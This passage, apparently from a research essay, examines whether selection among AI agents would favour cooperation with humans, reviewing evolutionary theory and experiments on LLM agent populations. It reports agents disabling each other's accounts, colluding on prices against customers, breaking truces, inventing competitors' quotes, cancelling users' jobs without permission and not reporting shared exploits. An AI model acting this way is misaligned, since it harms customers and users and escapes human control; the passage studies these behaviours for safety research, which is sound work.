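A soybean plant rewards its bacteria for nitrogen that the plant itself uses, but people could easily reward AIs for cooperation that benefits only other AIs. The fourth premise of the selection argument holds only if they don't. Evolutionary theory gives fairly precise conditions for helpful behaviour to spread, and these depend heavily on who gets the help.

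### Five ways for cooperation to spread

In the standard model, a cooperator gives up $c$ successors so that someone else gains a larger number, $b$, while a defector gives nothing. If individuals meet at random and know nothing about each other, defectors receive as much help as cooperators without giving any, so cooperators die out. For cooperation to survive, cooperators must receive more help than defectors do. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak identified five ways this can happen.

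| Route | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | $w > c/b$, where $w$ is the chance that the same two meet again | Two coding agents check each other's work every day |
| Indirect reciprocity | $q > c/b$, where $q$ is the chance of knowing another's reputation | An agent helps a stranger, and agents that hear of it help that agent later |
| Kinship | $r > c/b$, where $r$ is relatedness | An agent gives up computing time so that a copy of itself can finish a job |
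| Networks | $b/c > k$, where $k$ is the average number of neighbours | Agents share tools with two regular partners, who share theirs |
| Groups | $b/c > 1 + n/m$, where $n$ is the largest group size and $m$ the number of groups | Firms whose agents help one another grow, split and replace other firms |

Suppose help gives the recipient three times what the helper gives up. Selection can then favour cooperation if the chance that two agents meet again ($w$), the chance of knowing another agent's reputation ($q$) or the agents' relatedness ($r$) is above one-third, or if each agent has fewer than three neighbours on average. It can also favour cooperation if agents are split into more than five groups of up to ten.

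Direct reciprocity can easily include humans, but only those who can give something back. Nowak's condition assumes that both partners give and receive equal amounts. If they don't, the same reasoning gives $w > c/b_H$, where $c$ is the AI's cost and $b_H$ is what the human returns to it. For example, if helping someone has a cost of 1 and the AI has a 90% chance of dealing with them again ($w = 0.9$), cooperation is worthwhile when the person's return is worth more than about 1.11. How much the help benefits the person doesn't affect this threshold. Direct reciprocity therefore stops favoring cooperation with humans once they have little to offer AIs.

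With indirect reciprocity, the person who receives the help need not return it, but whoever deals with the agent next has to know how it treated people and take that into account. Suppose that $c/b$ is one-third, and that agents have an 80% chance of learning how a possible partner treated other AIs but only a 20% chance of learning how it treated humans. Selection would then favour agents that help AIs and neglect humans. People could narrow the gap by publishing complaints against agents, though a trading agent looking for a reliable supplier might have no reason to read them.

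Networks are probably the least useful route here. In the model, cooperators survive by forming clusters in which they help each other. A family and its household assistant could belong to such a cluster if the family helped in return. But for an agent with a thousand regular contacts, the benefit of helping would need to be a thousand times greater than what the agent gave up to help.

### Kinship and groups

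Under Hamilton's rule, kinship favors cooperation when relatedness exceeds the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. Relatedness is the chance of sharing a gene through common descent, which is one-half for brothers and one-eighth for cousins. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which he would break even genetically.

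An agent and an exact copy have a relatedness of 1, so selection could favour helping the copy whenever the copy gained more than the agent lost. Humans carry none of an AI's weights, prompts or templates, so their relatedness to it is zero. Kin selection therefore could not favour an AI helping a human at even a small loss to itself, however much the human gained.

Hendrycks concludes that kin selection would make AIs "nepotistic toward one another". He adds that people are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. He states Hamilton's rule backwards, saying that the ratio of cost to benefit must exceed relatedness, which would make sacrifice easiest between strangers. The correct rule, that relatedness must exceed this ratio, supports his conclusion that kinship won't protect humans.

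His prediction that AIs will be loyal to each other is less secure, because relatedness depends on which replicator is under selection. Two agents with the same weights and different prompts are as related as identical twins if selection acts on the weights, but may be unrelated if it acts on the prompts. If people mostly select among prompts, running on the same model may give agents little shared interest.

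Copies of today's models don't show much natural loyalty to each other either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict between three copies of one of the company's Claude models. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began disabling each other's accounts and running scripts that killed each other's programs. Anthropic repeated this 120 times with each of several models. With Mythos 5, a recent model, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

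This shows that kinship alone isn't enough to produce cooperation. It doesn't refute Hendrycks, who is predicting what selection would do over many generations, and nobody had selected these models for helping their copies. Similarity isn't enough either. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide themselves between two services. When they all had the same information, they left capacity unused. Giving each agent its own random number reduced the loss, because the agents then had some basis for choosing differently.

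Group selection could include humans more easily, since a group can contain members of different species. Hendrycks objects that AI-only groups would outcompete mixed ones unless the humans added something. He also expects group selection to make AIs kind to their own group and vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are.

Laws could change which groups succeed, for example by giving computing power only to firms that humans run. That would answer the first objection but not the second, because if a firm's staff and agents prosper together, selection may favour agents that look after the firm's staff and cheat the public.

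### Could competition preserve human values?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more optimistic about competition. In a talk in December 2025, he argued against the fear that AIs competing for resources would lose every value that didn't help them multiply.

1. Competition in nature is already about as fierce as it can get, yet it has produced enormous variety instead of one organism that displaced all the others.
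2. Human values came out of that competition. Affection helped people to work together, and anger helped them to deal with cheats.
3. These values lasted because cooperation is a strong way to compete. A group can defeat individuals who fight alone.
4. Cultures turned the underlying drives into principles such as justice and duty, which language models learn from human writing.
5. Competing AIs will face similar problems of cooperation, so they may keep those principles or arrive at similar ones.

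The first step is sound, but it shows only that competition preserves variety. Organisms can be varied without caring about anything, as plankton are. The second and third steps matter more, because they undermine the assumption that competition must produce ruthless individuals. Millidge even thinks weaker competition could be worse for values, because they would drift and most random changes to them would be bad.

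The problem is in the fifth step. Millidge says that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions: roughly equal power, gains from working together, ways to stop cheats, memory of past conduct and good communication. Agents also need limited computing power, so that following a rule such as "don't steal" takes less computation than working out when stealing would benefit them. Several of these conditions could hold better among AIs than among people, because AIs may be able to remember everything and inspect each other's code. But advanced AIs and humans would not have roughly equal power. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect AIs to treat each other decently, but much less reason to expect them to treat humans that way.

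Values can extend beyond the situations that produced them. People are kind to pets and to strangers they'll never meet again. If AIs learned honesty as a general rule, they might apply it to humans without calculating whether humans could retaliate. That seems to me the best hope in the argument, but Millidge weakens it by allowing that AIs might have enough computing power to find every case where breaking the rule would benefit them.

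He also expects a mostly well-meaning population of AIs to band together against a rogue AI. An AI that wanted to turn the world into paper clips would threaten every other AI, so the others would have a strong motive to stop it. They would have no such motive to stop an AI that harmed only humans, unless they already cared about humans.

### Humans and AIs as one evolutionary unit

AIs would have a more dependable stake in humans if neither could reproduce without the other. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in 2025 that humans and AIs might become a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes once merged to form the complex cell. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a version in which humans would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would handle information.

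Selection can act on human-AI pairs only if offspring pairs resemble parent pairs. Children already inherit their parents' genes, but Rainey (2023) explains in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that they would also have to receive an AI device carrying the algorithms shaped by their parents' use. A law could require everyone to have such a device and pass on its contents. An AI lineage could then spread only if its human family did, so a lineage that harmed its family would also harm itself.

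Rainey tested the principle on bacteria. His laboratory filled 60 small wells with a mixture of red and green cells. Every 48 hours, the researchers discarded 30 of the mixtures and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose which to discard at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the most evenly mixed wells, both colours survived. Selection on partnerships can therefore protect the slower partner, which would be the humans in a partnership with AI.

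However, AIs don't stay in one family the way each mixture stayed in its own well. A company can copy a popular assistant into a million households in a day, and any of them can replace it the next day. An assistant that harmed its first household could still spread if it appealed to enough others. AI generations are also far shorter than human ones, so selection among AIs could change them many times over before selection among families had much effect.

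Joint inheritance wouldn't guarantee humans a good position either. One of the microbes that formed the complex cell became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, warns that humans could end up in a similarly subordinate role. He thinks this might happen first in businesses. If a firm's routines and knowledge were stored in AI systems, copies of those systems could start new firms and recruit staff, and competition would favour firms whose staff obeyed the AI. Such firms would have an interest in keeping their workers productive, as a farmer has an interest in healthy cows. Hochberg, quoted by the Max Planck Institute, calls such a transition "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening".

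### Honest agents that cheat their customers

Suppose two AI agents sell the same product, which costs them 10 a unit. A hundred customers each buy one unit per round and would pay up to 16. Competition keeps the price at 11, so each agent sells 50 units and earns 50. Then the agents agree to charge 15, and each earns 250. An agent that broke the agreement by charging 14 would win every customer and earn 400 for one round, after which the price would fall back to 11.

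Keeping the agreement is more profitable than breaking it if the chance of another round is above 43%. This is direct reciprocity as Nowak describes it. The agents are patient and trustworthy with each other, and each gives up a quick profit for the other's benefit, but their cooperation costs their customers an extra 400 a round.

Real agents do similar things. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete on price and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used a public board to match each other's prices to the penny. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), agents charged more than the competitive price under two prompts, neither of which told them to collude. Under a prompt that stressed long-run profit, they sometimes charged more than a monopolist would.

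Selecting agents for profit could make collusion between them worse. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that optimising the prompts of pricing agents made their collusion more stable and brought profits closer to the monopoly level. The effect carried over to new markets.

Collusion can weaken as more agents take part, though. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents charged about 22% more than the competitive price, four charged 11% more and five only 3% more. Collusion also broke down when language-model agents faced agents with a simpler learning algorithm that couldn't interpret their signals. This supports Brin's wish for many separate AIs, provided that they are different, since Anthropic's groups of up to eight similar agents had no trouble colluding.

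AI agents sometimes break their agreements with each other. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 joined price agreements in a test by the company Andon Labs and then broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Customers may benefit when sellers break price agreements, but doing so doesn't suggest good character. The same model also invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers.

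Brin would pay an agent to expose the agreement. In the example, if there is a 90% chance of another round each time, an agent can expect to earn 2,500 by staying silent and 500 by competing, so the payment would have to exceed 2,000. That would be a good bargain because customers would save 4,000, but it would also tempt agents to form cartels just to report them. Agents also may not think of reporting. In one real incident, agents used exploits that others had posted on a message board, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the group.

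### One agent for each person

Agents can also fail humans in general while each is loyal to one human. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave groups of users a shared resource that couldn't satisfy everyone. They compared a single agent serving all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Across 77 scenarios with up to five models, the teams did worse on average in all four settings.

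In one setting, researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64% of the best possible result, a team whose agents could talk to each other reached 30%, and a team whose agents couldn't talk reached 7%. In a fully booked clinic, agents had to fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the Opus 5 coordinator succeeded 85% of the time and the team 70%. When personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, the coordinator met one user's particular request about twice as often as the team did.

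Much of this came from confusion rather than selfishness. As the teams sharing a budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, the user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before seeing it.

Such problems are fairly simple to fix. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without this change. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from about 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. So separate agents don't have to produce worse results than a single coordinator, and there is no need to give one coordinator all the work, which would leave few agents to select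 among.

When agents shared a budget, GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did. Yet runs with such interference usually had a higher total score than runs of the same scenario without it. Copying the agents with the best group results might therefore spread agents that override people.

### What a reward scheme has to measure

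The price agreement shows how much the choice of measure matters. The table compares the results of one round for two agents that collude and two that compete.

| Measure | Colluding pair | Competing pair | Which pair scores better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept with other AIs | All | None made | Colluding |
| Profit for each agent | 250 | 50 | Colluding |
| Customers' gain, compared with the most they would pay | 100 | 500 | Competing |
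| Total gain for agents and customers | 600 | 600 | Neither |

Only the customers' gain can be used to pick out the agents that people would want to copy. The total gain is the same with or without collusion, because collusion in this example just moves money from customers to agents. In a real market, some customers would stop buying, so the total would fall a little, but by less than the customers lost.

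A reward scheme has to measure an agent's effects on humans separately from its effects on other AIs, so that gains to AIs can't hide losses to people. It must include people who neither own the agent nor buy from it, and record who lost as well as the total gain. It also needs a baseline, such as the price customers would have paid if the agents had competed. The most informative cases will involve people who can neither help the agent in return nor damage its reputation, since reciprocity gives it no reason to treat them well.

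## Experiments on populations of language-model agents

Selection can also change traits that people do not measure, and researchers have begun to observe this in populations of language-model agents. The experiments are small and none selected for friendliness, but they test parts of the selection argument with real models instead of invented numbers.

### An arithmetic market

Pilgrim and colleagues' market for arithmetic, which produced the short, mostly wrong answers mentioned earlier, is the most carefully controlled of these experiments. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the same problem each round, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. The agents differed only in their system prompts. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One version fined an agent 500 for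 a wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged 1 unit for each *token*, the word or piece of a word in which a model produces text.

An agent with a negative balance went bankrupt. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation", and gave the rewritten prompt to a new agent. Neither the agents nor the Claude that rewrote the prompts had access to the market's rules. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback on their performance, so they could not respond to incentives by adjusting their conduct to earn more. Any change must therefore have come from selection or the rewriting itself.

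Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times, with 25 rounds per run. They also ran a neutral version with no payments, in which they replaced two random agents each round with rewritten copies of other random agents.

| Version | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
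| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

The neutral version has variation and inheritance, but an agent's success doesn't depend on anything it does. Any change must therefore come from the transmission term of the Price equation or from chance. Accuracy still rose by 29 points, perhaps because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, but with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. If the rise was real, rewriting may account for about half of the 57-point improvement in the market with fines. When tokens had a price, selection acted against the effect of rewriting, and accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral version.

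Accuracy collapsed in that market, even though agents were not charged for it, because it was correlated with length. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average accuracy and average number of tokens was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The correlation was almost as high in the neutral version (0.78), so selection did not create it. It arose because the model does sums better when it writes out the steps. Charging for tokens favoured prompts that told agents to skip those steps, such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

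The charge was also harder to avoid than the fine. At the start, fines cost the average agent about 315 units a round and token charges about 309. Agents earned 100 units a round for answering, so in either market the average agent lost more than 200 units a round and would go bankrupt in about five rounds. To break even, agents subject to fines needed 80% accuracy, which the final population exceeded. Agents subject to charges had to answer in 100 tokens, but the final population still used 160. About two agents therefore went bankrupt each round in the market with charges, compared with 0.7 in the market with fines. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents were descended from a single one of the original twenty.

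A customer who cared about the answers would soon notice they were wrong and could add a fine for errors. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing such mixed markets. But a fine works only if someone checks the answers, and selection could do more lasting damage to a trait that nobody checks. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a similar link in training, where fine-tuning models on insecure code made them misbehave much more widely.

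Correlations between traits can also help friendliness spread, as in the earlier example of the company that kept assistants for their warnings and ended up with more friendly ones. But people would need to measure the correlation in the models they use, and measure it again in each new model, which might not have it.

### Selecting for success in cooperative games

Other experiments study cooperation itself. In a *donor game*, one player gives up some of its resources so that another gains more. In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had 12 agents play this game repeatedly. The six highest earners survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after receiving the survivors' advice. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, after ten generations cooperation had increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o, and not reliably increased among those built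 on Gemini 1.5.

The same selection rule thus had opposite effects on different models. But there was no control run without selection, so some of the change may have come from how each model wrote new strategies. For example, a model might become more generous each time it read another agent's advice, regardless of which agents had survived.

These models are now old. The closest test of newer ones is Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), which uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It applied the procedure from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) to four later models, asking them to write complete strategies for the game with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude, which were turned into computer programs and played in matches of 1,000 rounds. In each round, both players earned 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if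 they defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator 0.

Selection took place in a simulated population of 12 agents. At each step, one agent was copied, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaced another agent. This continued until only one attitude was left. If scores made no difference, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, so that share is the baseline for luck. In the conditions with errors, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs that ended with only aggressive agents.

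| Starting population | Expected by luck | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third aggressive | 33% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| One-third aggressive, with errors | 33% | 24% | 14% | 20% | 31% |
| Two-thirds aggressive | 67% | 12% | 22% | 24% | 36% |
| Two-thirds aggressive, with errors | 67% | 60% | 52% | 61% | 63% |

The third row shows the most encouraging result in this section. Aggressive agents began with a two-to-one majority but usually lost, even though nobody outside the game rewarded cooperation. They lost because the cooperative strategies retaliated, which is a form of direct reciprocity. Claude's cooperative strategies cooperated with aggressive ones only 30% of the time, and both sides averaged 1.89 points a round, compared with 2.98 when two cooperative strategies played each other.

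Errors removed most of this advantage, since a strategy that retaliates responds to an accident as it would to an attack. When aggressive agents were in the majority and errors were common, three of the four models produced results within seven points of chance. When the prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies took over in 77% of runs, more than expected by chance.

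Zúñiga Bolívar also had the models criticise and rewrite their strategies. This raised the share of victories won by Claude's aggressive agents from 2% to 23% when all three attitudes started in equal numbers. However, the rewritten aggressive strategies averaged 2.43 points against each other, which is possible only if they cooperated much of the time. Frequent cooperation was apparently a good way to pursue an aggressive aim. Selection by score can do little to separate such agents from ones that a user asked to be cooperative, because their scores are nearly the same.

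*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes 50 GPT-4o agents that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on several kinds of network, which determined who met whom. Their prompts were copied and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation lasted on every network and in English, French and Hindi, but its stability depended heavily on both the network and the language, even though the language of a prompt has no effect on the payoffs. Testing a population only in English could therefore give a wrong prediction of how it would evolve in Hindi.

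### Rules that make cooperation profitable

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested the same agents under different rules. They used six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game (where one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns) and the traveller's dilemma (where two players name prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other).

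When the models played these games once without any extra rules, all except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms.

- *Repetition.* The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and remember the last three rounds.
- *Reputation.* Players change partners each round but can see a new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
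- *Mediation.* Players may let a third party choose for them. It announces in advance what it will do, depending on how many players delegate to it.
- *Contracts.* Players may agree on payments to each other that depend on what each one does.

For the last two, each agent proposed a mediator or contract and the group voted on the proposals. The next table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The right-hand column shows the result after selection, which Tewolde and colleagues calculated from the measured payoffs. They started with equal shares of the six models and let those with higher payoffs gain share for 1,000 steps.

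| Mechanism | Equal shares of all six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

This separates the effect of incentives from that of selection. Contracts raised the average from 0.07 to 0.80 before any model had gained or lost share, so most of the improvement came from incentives. Selection added the last 0.20. With repetition, the incentive effect was about 0.52 and selection added 0.41. Without a mechanism, selection removed what little cooperation there was. Copying the highest earners therefore led to nearly full cooperation or almost none, depending on the rules.

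Without a mechanism, GPT-4o did badly because it cooperated about half the time in most of the games and the other models exploited this. With mediation or contracts, it was the least successful model because it was unreliable, sometimes recognising the best move and then choosing at random to "stay unpredictable". The two versions of Gemini did best against the populations that selection produced. Early success did not reliably predict later success, because the available partners changed. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end.

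The weak results for reputation count against Brin's proposal, which relies on AIs refusing to deal with those that have bad records. The models readily punished bad conduct, defecting 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. But they were poor at rewarding good conduct, and cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. Extra information about a partner's past made the results slightly worse.

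The models fall short of the theory here. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller form of reputation, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation among rational players, provided that repeated interactions are likely enough to continue. They also note that universal defection remains stable under the same rules. Agents still have to settle on cooperation, which seems easier when they can read and sign a contract than when they must infer each other's intentions from past moves.

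Contracts have limits outside simple games because nobody can list every possible action in advance. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* proves that when contracts can't distinguish all the relevant circumstances, some welfare is lost that no common mechanism can recover. That is a reason to want agents that give weight to other people's welfare even when no contract requires it. CoopEval did not select for such agents. The models usually explained their cooperation, at least partly, as a way to maximise their own points, which they had been instructed to do.

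### Small groups and large groups

Direct retaliation requires knowing who defected, but assistants could be anonymous when many of them share a resource, such as an online service that slows down when it gets too many requests. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users in this kind of situation. Each user picked one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either "Collective" or "Selfish". The models had written 512 strategies for each instruction in each game. Each strategy was given the number of players who had cooperated in the last round, but not their identities.

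In each generation, every user's assistant played four games in random groups. The user then looked at one other user's results and decided whether to copy that user's model and instruction. If the two users' scores are $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability that user $i$ copies user $j$ is

$$p_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_j-\pi_i)}}$$

A user copied an equally successful peer half the time. Even a user with the worst possible score copied one with the best possible score only 73% of the time, so selection was fairly weak. Each user's model and instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing at random in each generation. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for 2,000 generations, with groups of 4 or 64.

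The experiments used three games: a public goods game, a game in which half the group had to contribute to avert a disaster, and a game in which players harvested a resource that regrew unless too many of them took too much. The table shows how many users ended up with the Collective instruction and where the group's welfare fell between the worst and best possible results.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
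|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Random changes favour neither instruction, so without selection about half of the users would be Collective on average. Selection raised the Collective share above half in only one of the six cases, and only slightly. The small groups did well largely because they preserved a substantial minority of Collective agents, or because the Selfish strategies were fairly cooperative.

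Willis and colleagues attribute the difference to a form of group selection. If half of all users are Collective, one in sixteen random groups of four will be entirely Collective. These groups do well, and other users copy them. A random group of 64 will almost never be entirely Collective, so Collective and Selfish agents get nearly the same results, except that Selfish agents gain by not contributing.

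Contributing to the public goods game also becomes less rewarding as groups grow, because the pool always doubles, however many players share it. Players get back half of their own contributions in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Some of the collapse reflects this change in payoffs, and an experiment that increased the pool's multiplier along with the group size could show how much.

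Selection in large groups also favoured an especially damaging variant, GPT's Selfish strategies. With groups of 64, 65% of users ended up with them in the public goods game and 80% in the disaster game. Groups made up entirely of these strategies had close to the lowest possible welfare in the public goods game. Gemini's Selfish strategies had maintained good welfare in that game, but only 16% of users had them at the end.

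This looks inconsistent with Zúñiga Bolívar's finding that cooperative agents usually win, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the method of selection or the size of the population explains the difference. It seems at least as likely to me that the results differ because an agent in the prisoner's dilemma could withhold cooperation from a particular defector, while an agent in the large anonymous groups could only withhold it from everyone. If so, in markets for agents, dividing them into pairs or small teams with known members could matter more than choosing the most cooperative model.

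Tests of a few agents may also mislead for reasons unrelated to selection. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can magnify individual models' biases, create new ones, or reverse the models' preferences. These effects changed with group size, but not in proportion to it.

### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

An agent may cooperate in an experiment regardless of the situation it faces. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this by varying the risk of loss in a game. Six players began with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds each could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reached 120, everyone kept their remaining units. Otherwise, they all lost them with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 100%.

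Each player's equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves 20 of the original 40. When the risk of disaster is 10%, keeping all 40 is worth 36 on average, so contributing is the worse choice. At 90%, keeping everything is worth 4 on average, so contributing is better for the group. The break-even point is 50%. In the original experiment with humans, half of the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

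When each model played with copies of itself, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about 20 units each at every positive level of risk, and Grok 4.20 contributed far more than its share. At zero risk, contributions protected nobody and were lost. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing, but the other four models still contributed, from 18 units for Qwen to 37 for Grok. An extreme dislike of risk could explain contributing to avoid even a small chance of ruin, but it can't explain the contributions at zero risk.

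When asked separately during the game, most of the models (Claude, Gemini and GPT) usually identified which plan would earn more at a given level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing at zero risk but still contributed their full share at 10% risk.

These models contributed even to a pool that helped no one, so their contributions are poor evidence that they care about others or that rewards would work. An agent that contributes the same amount whatever is at stake will respond little to incentives, although selection can still act on it, because a fixed habit is easy to inherit. The CoopEval models responded strongly to contracts, but they were explicitly told to maximise their own points. How much an AI responds to rewards may depend a good deal on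 whether its instructions tell it to pursue them.

Fixed habits can also fail when different models play together. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target every time by contributing exactly enough. Qwen usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from such mixed groups to calculate which model would spread if agents copied others that earned more. In a population of six, everyone plays in the same group. Qwen had the advantage there, even when it caused the group to fail, because the player who contributes least earns more than the rest of its group unless a failed group is certain to lose everything. At 90% risk, groups reached the target in 47% of games when selection determined the model, compared with 76% when the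 model was picked at random.

With a population of 30, still playing in groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Agents now competed with members of other groups too, so ruining their own group hurt their relative standing more. The shift to Gemini appeared in populations as small as seven or eight, but it did not hold when selection was weak or when the researchers removed certain models from the options. At low risk, Qwen won in both populations.

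Willis and colleagues found that larger groups reduced cooperation, whereas here a larger population divided into groups of the same size increased it. These findings are compatible because cooperation does best when its benefits stay within a small group and competition extends beyond it. A company that ranked agents only against their own teammates would therefore tend to promote whichever agent did least for the team. Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Luis Celiktemel and others in which prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under selection between groups.

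### When punishment does not help

In theory, sanctions do much to keep cooperators common, but they work only if agents punish the right targets and those targets either change their behaviour or become less common. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, repeated a well-known human experiment with models from the Qwen 2.5 family to test whether they punish the right targets and whether the targets change their behaviour. Four players each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and could put any number into a pool, where each token returned 0.4 tokens to every player. In one version, they could then pay 1 token to take 3 from another player.

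In humans, the opportunity to punish raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. In Qwen's instruction-following models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens when punishment was available.

In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, sometimes from the first round. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more. Teo found almost no sign of retaliation among the agents, although retaliation for earlier punishment may explain why some humans punish generous players. Calling the sanction a "fee" or "deduction" made no consistent difference.

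The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between humans and agents. Without punishment, human contributions typically fall over the course of the game, by 0.91 tokens a round in the data Teo used, which leaves plenty of room for punishment to raise them. The agents' contributions mostly stayed level or rose. The 7-billion-weight model contributed 15.6 of its 20 tokens in the final round without punishment, so it could gain at most 4.4. The 32-billion-weight model contributed 8.0 and had room to gain 12, but its contributions fell by half a token with punishment.

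These models are also small and old. Teo warns that the pattern of targeting varied with model size and wording, and that the software recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment. Most importantly, there was no selection. Under selection, punishment can reduce the number of bad agents without changing anyone's conduct, if punished agents leave fewer copies. But if agents punish the most generous players, selection would remove those players instead.

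Better reasoning may not make agents more cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to enforce norms. Groups with more of them earned less in repeated games. In CoopEval, recent models without explicit reasoning defected too, so reasoning is probably not the only cause. Either way, a population of capable agents can't be relied on to police itself without rewards. This supports Brin's idea of rewarding AIs for reporting misconduct, if someone checks the reports.

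### How the experiments differ

The studies disagree partly because they mean different things by selection. The next table compares those that included it.

| Study | What successors inherited | What decided success | Did agents know the rules of the game? | Control for luck or biased copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | A rewritten system prompt | Profit and bankruptcy in a market | No | Neutral version with random removal |
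| Vallinder and Hughes | Advice from surviving agents | Earnings, with the top half surviving | Yes | None |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | An attitude | Scores in a simulated population | Yes, when writing strategies | Comparison with starting shares |
| Tewolde and colleagues | The choice of model | A calculation from measured payoffs | Yes | Not needed, since the calculation has no luck or mutation |
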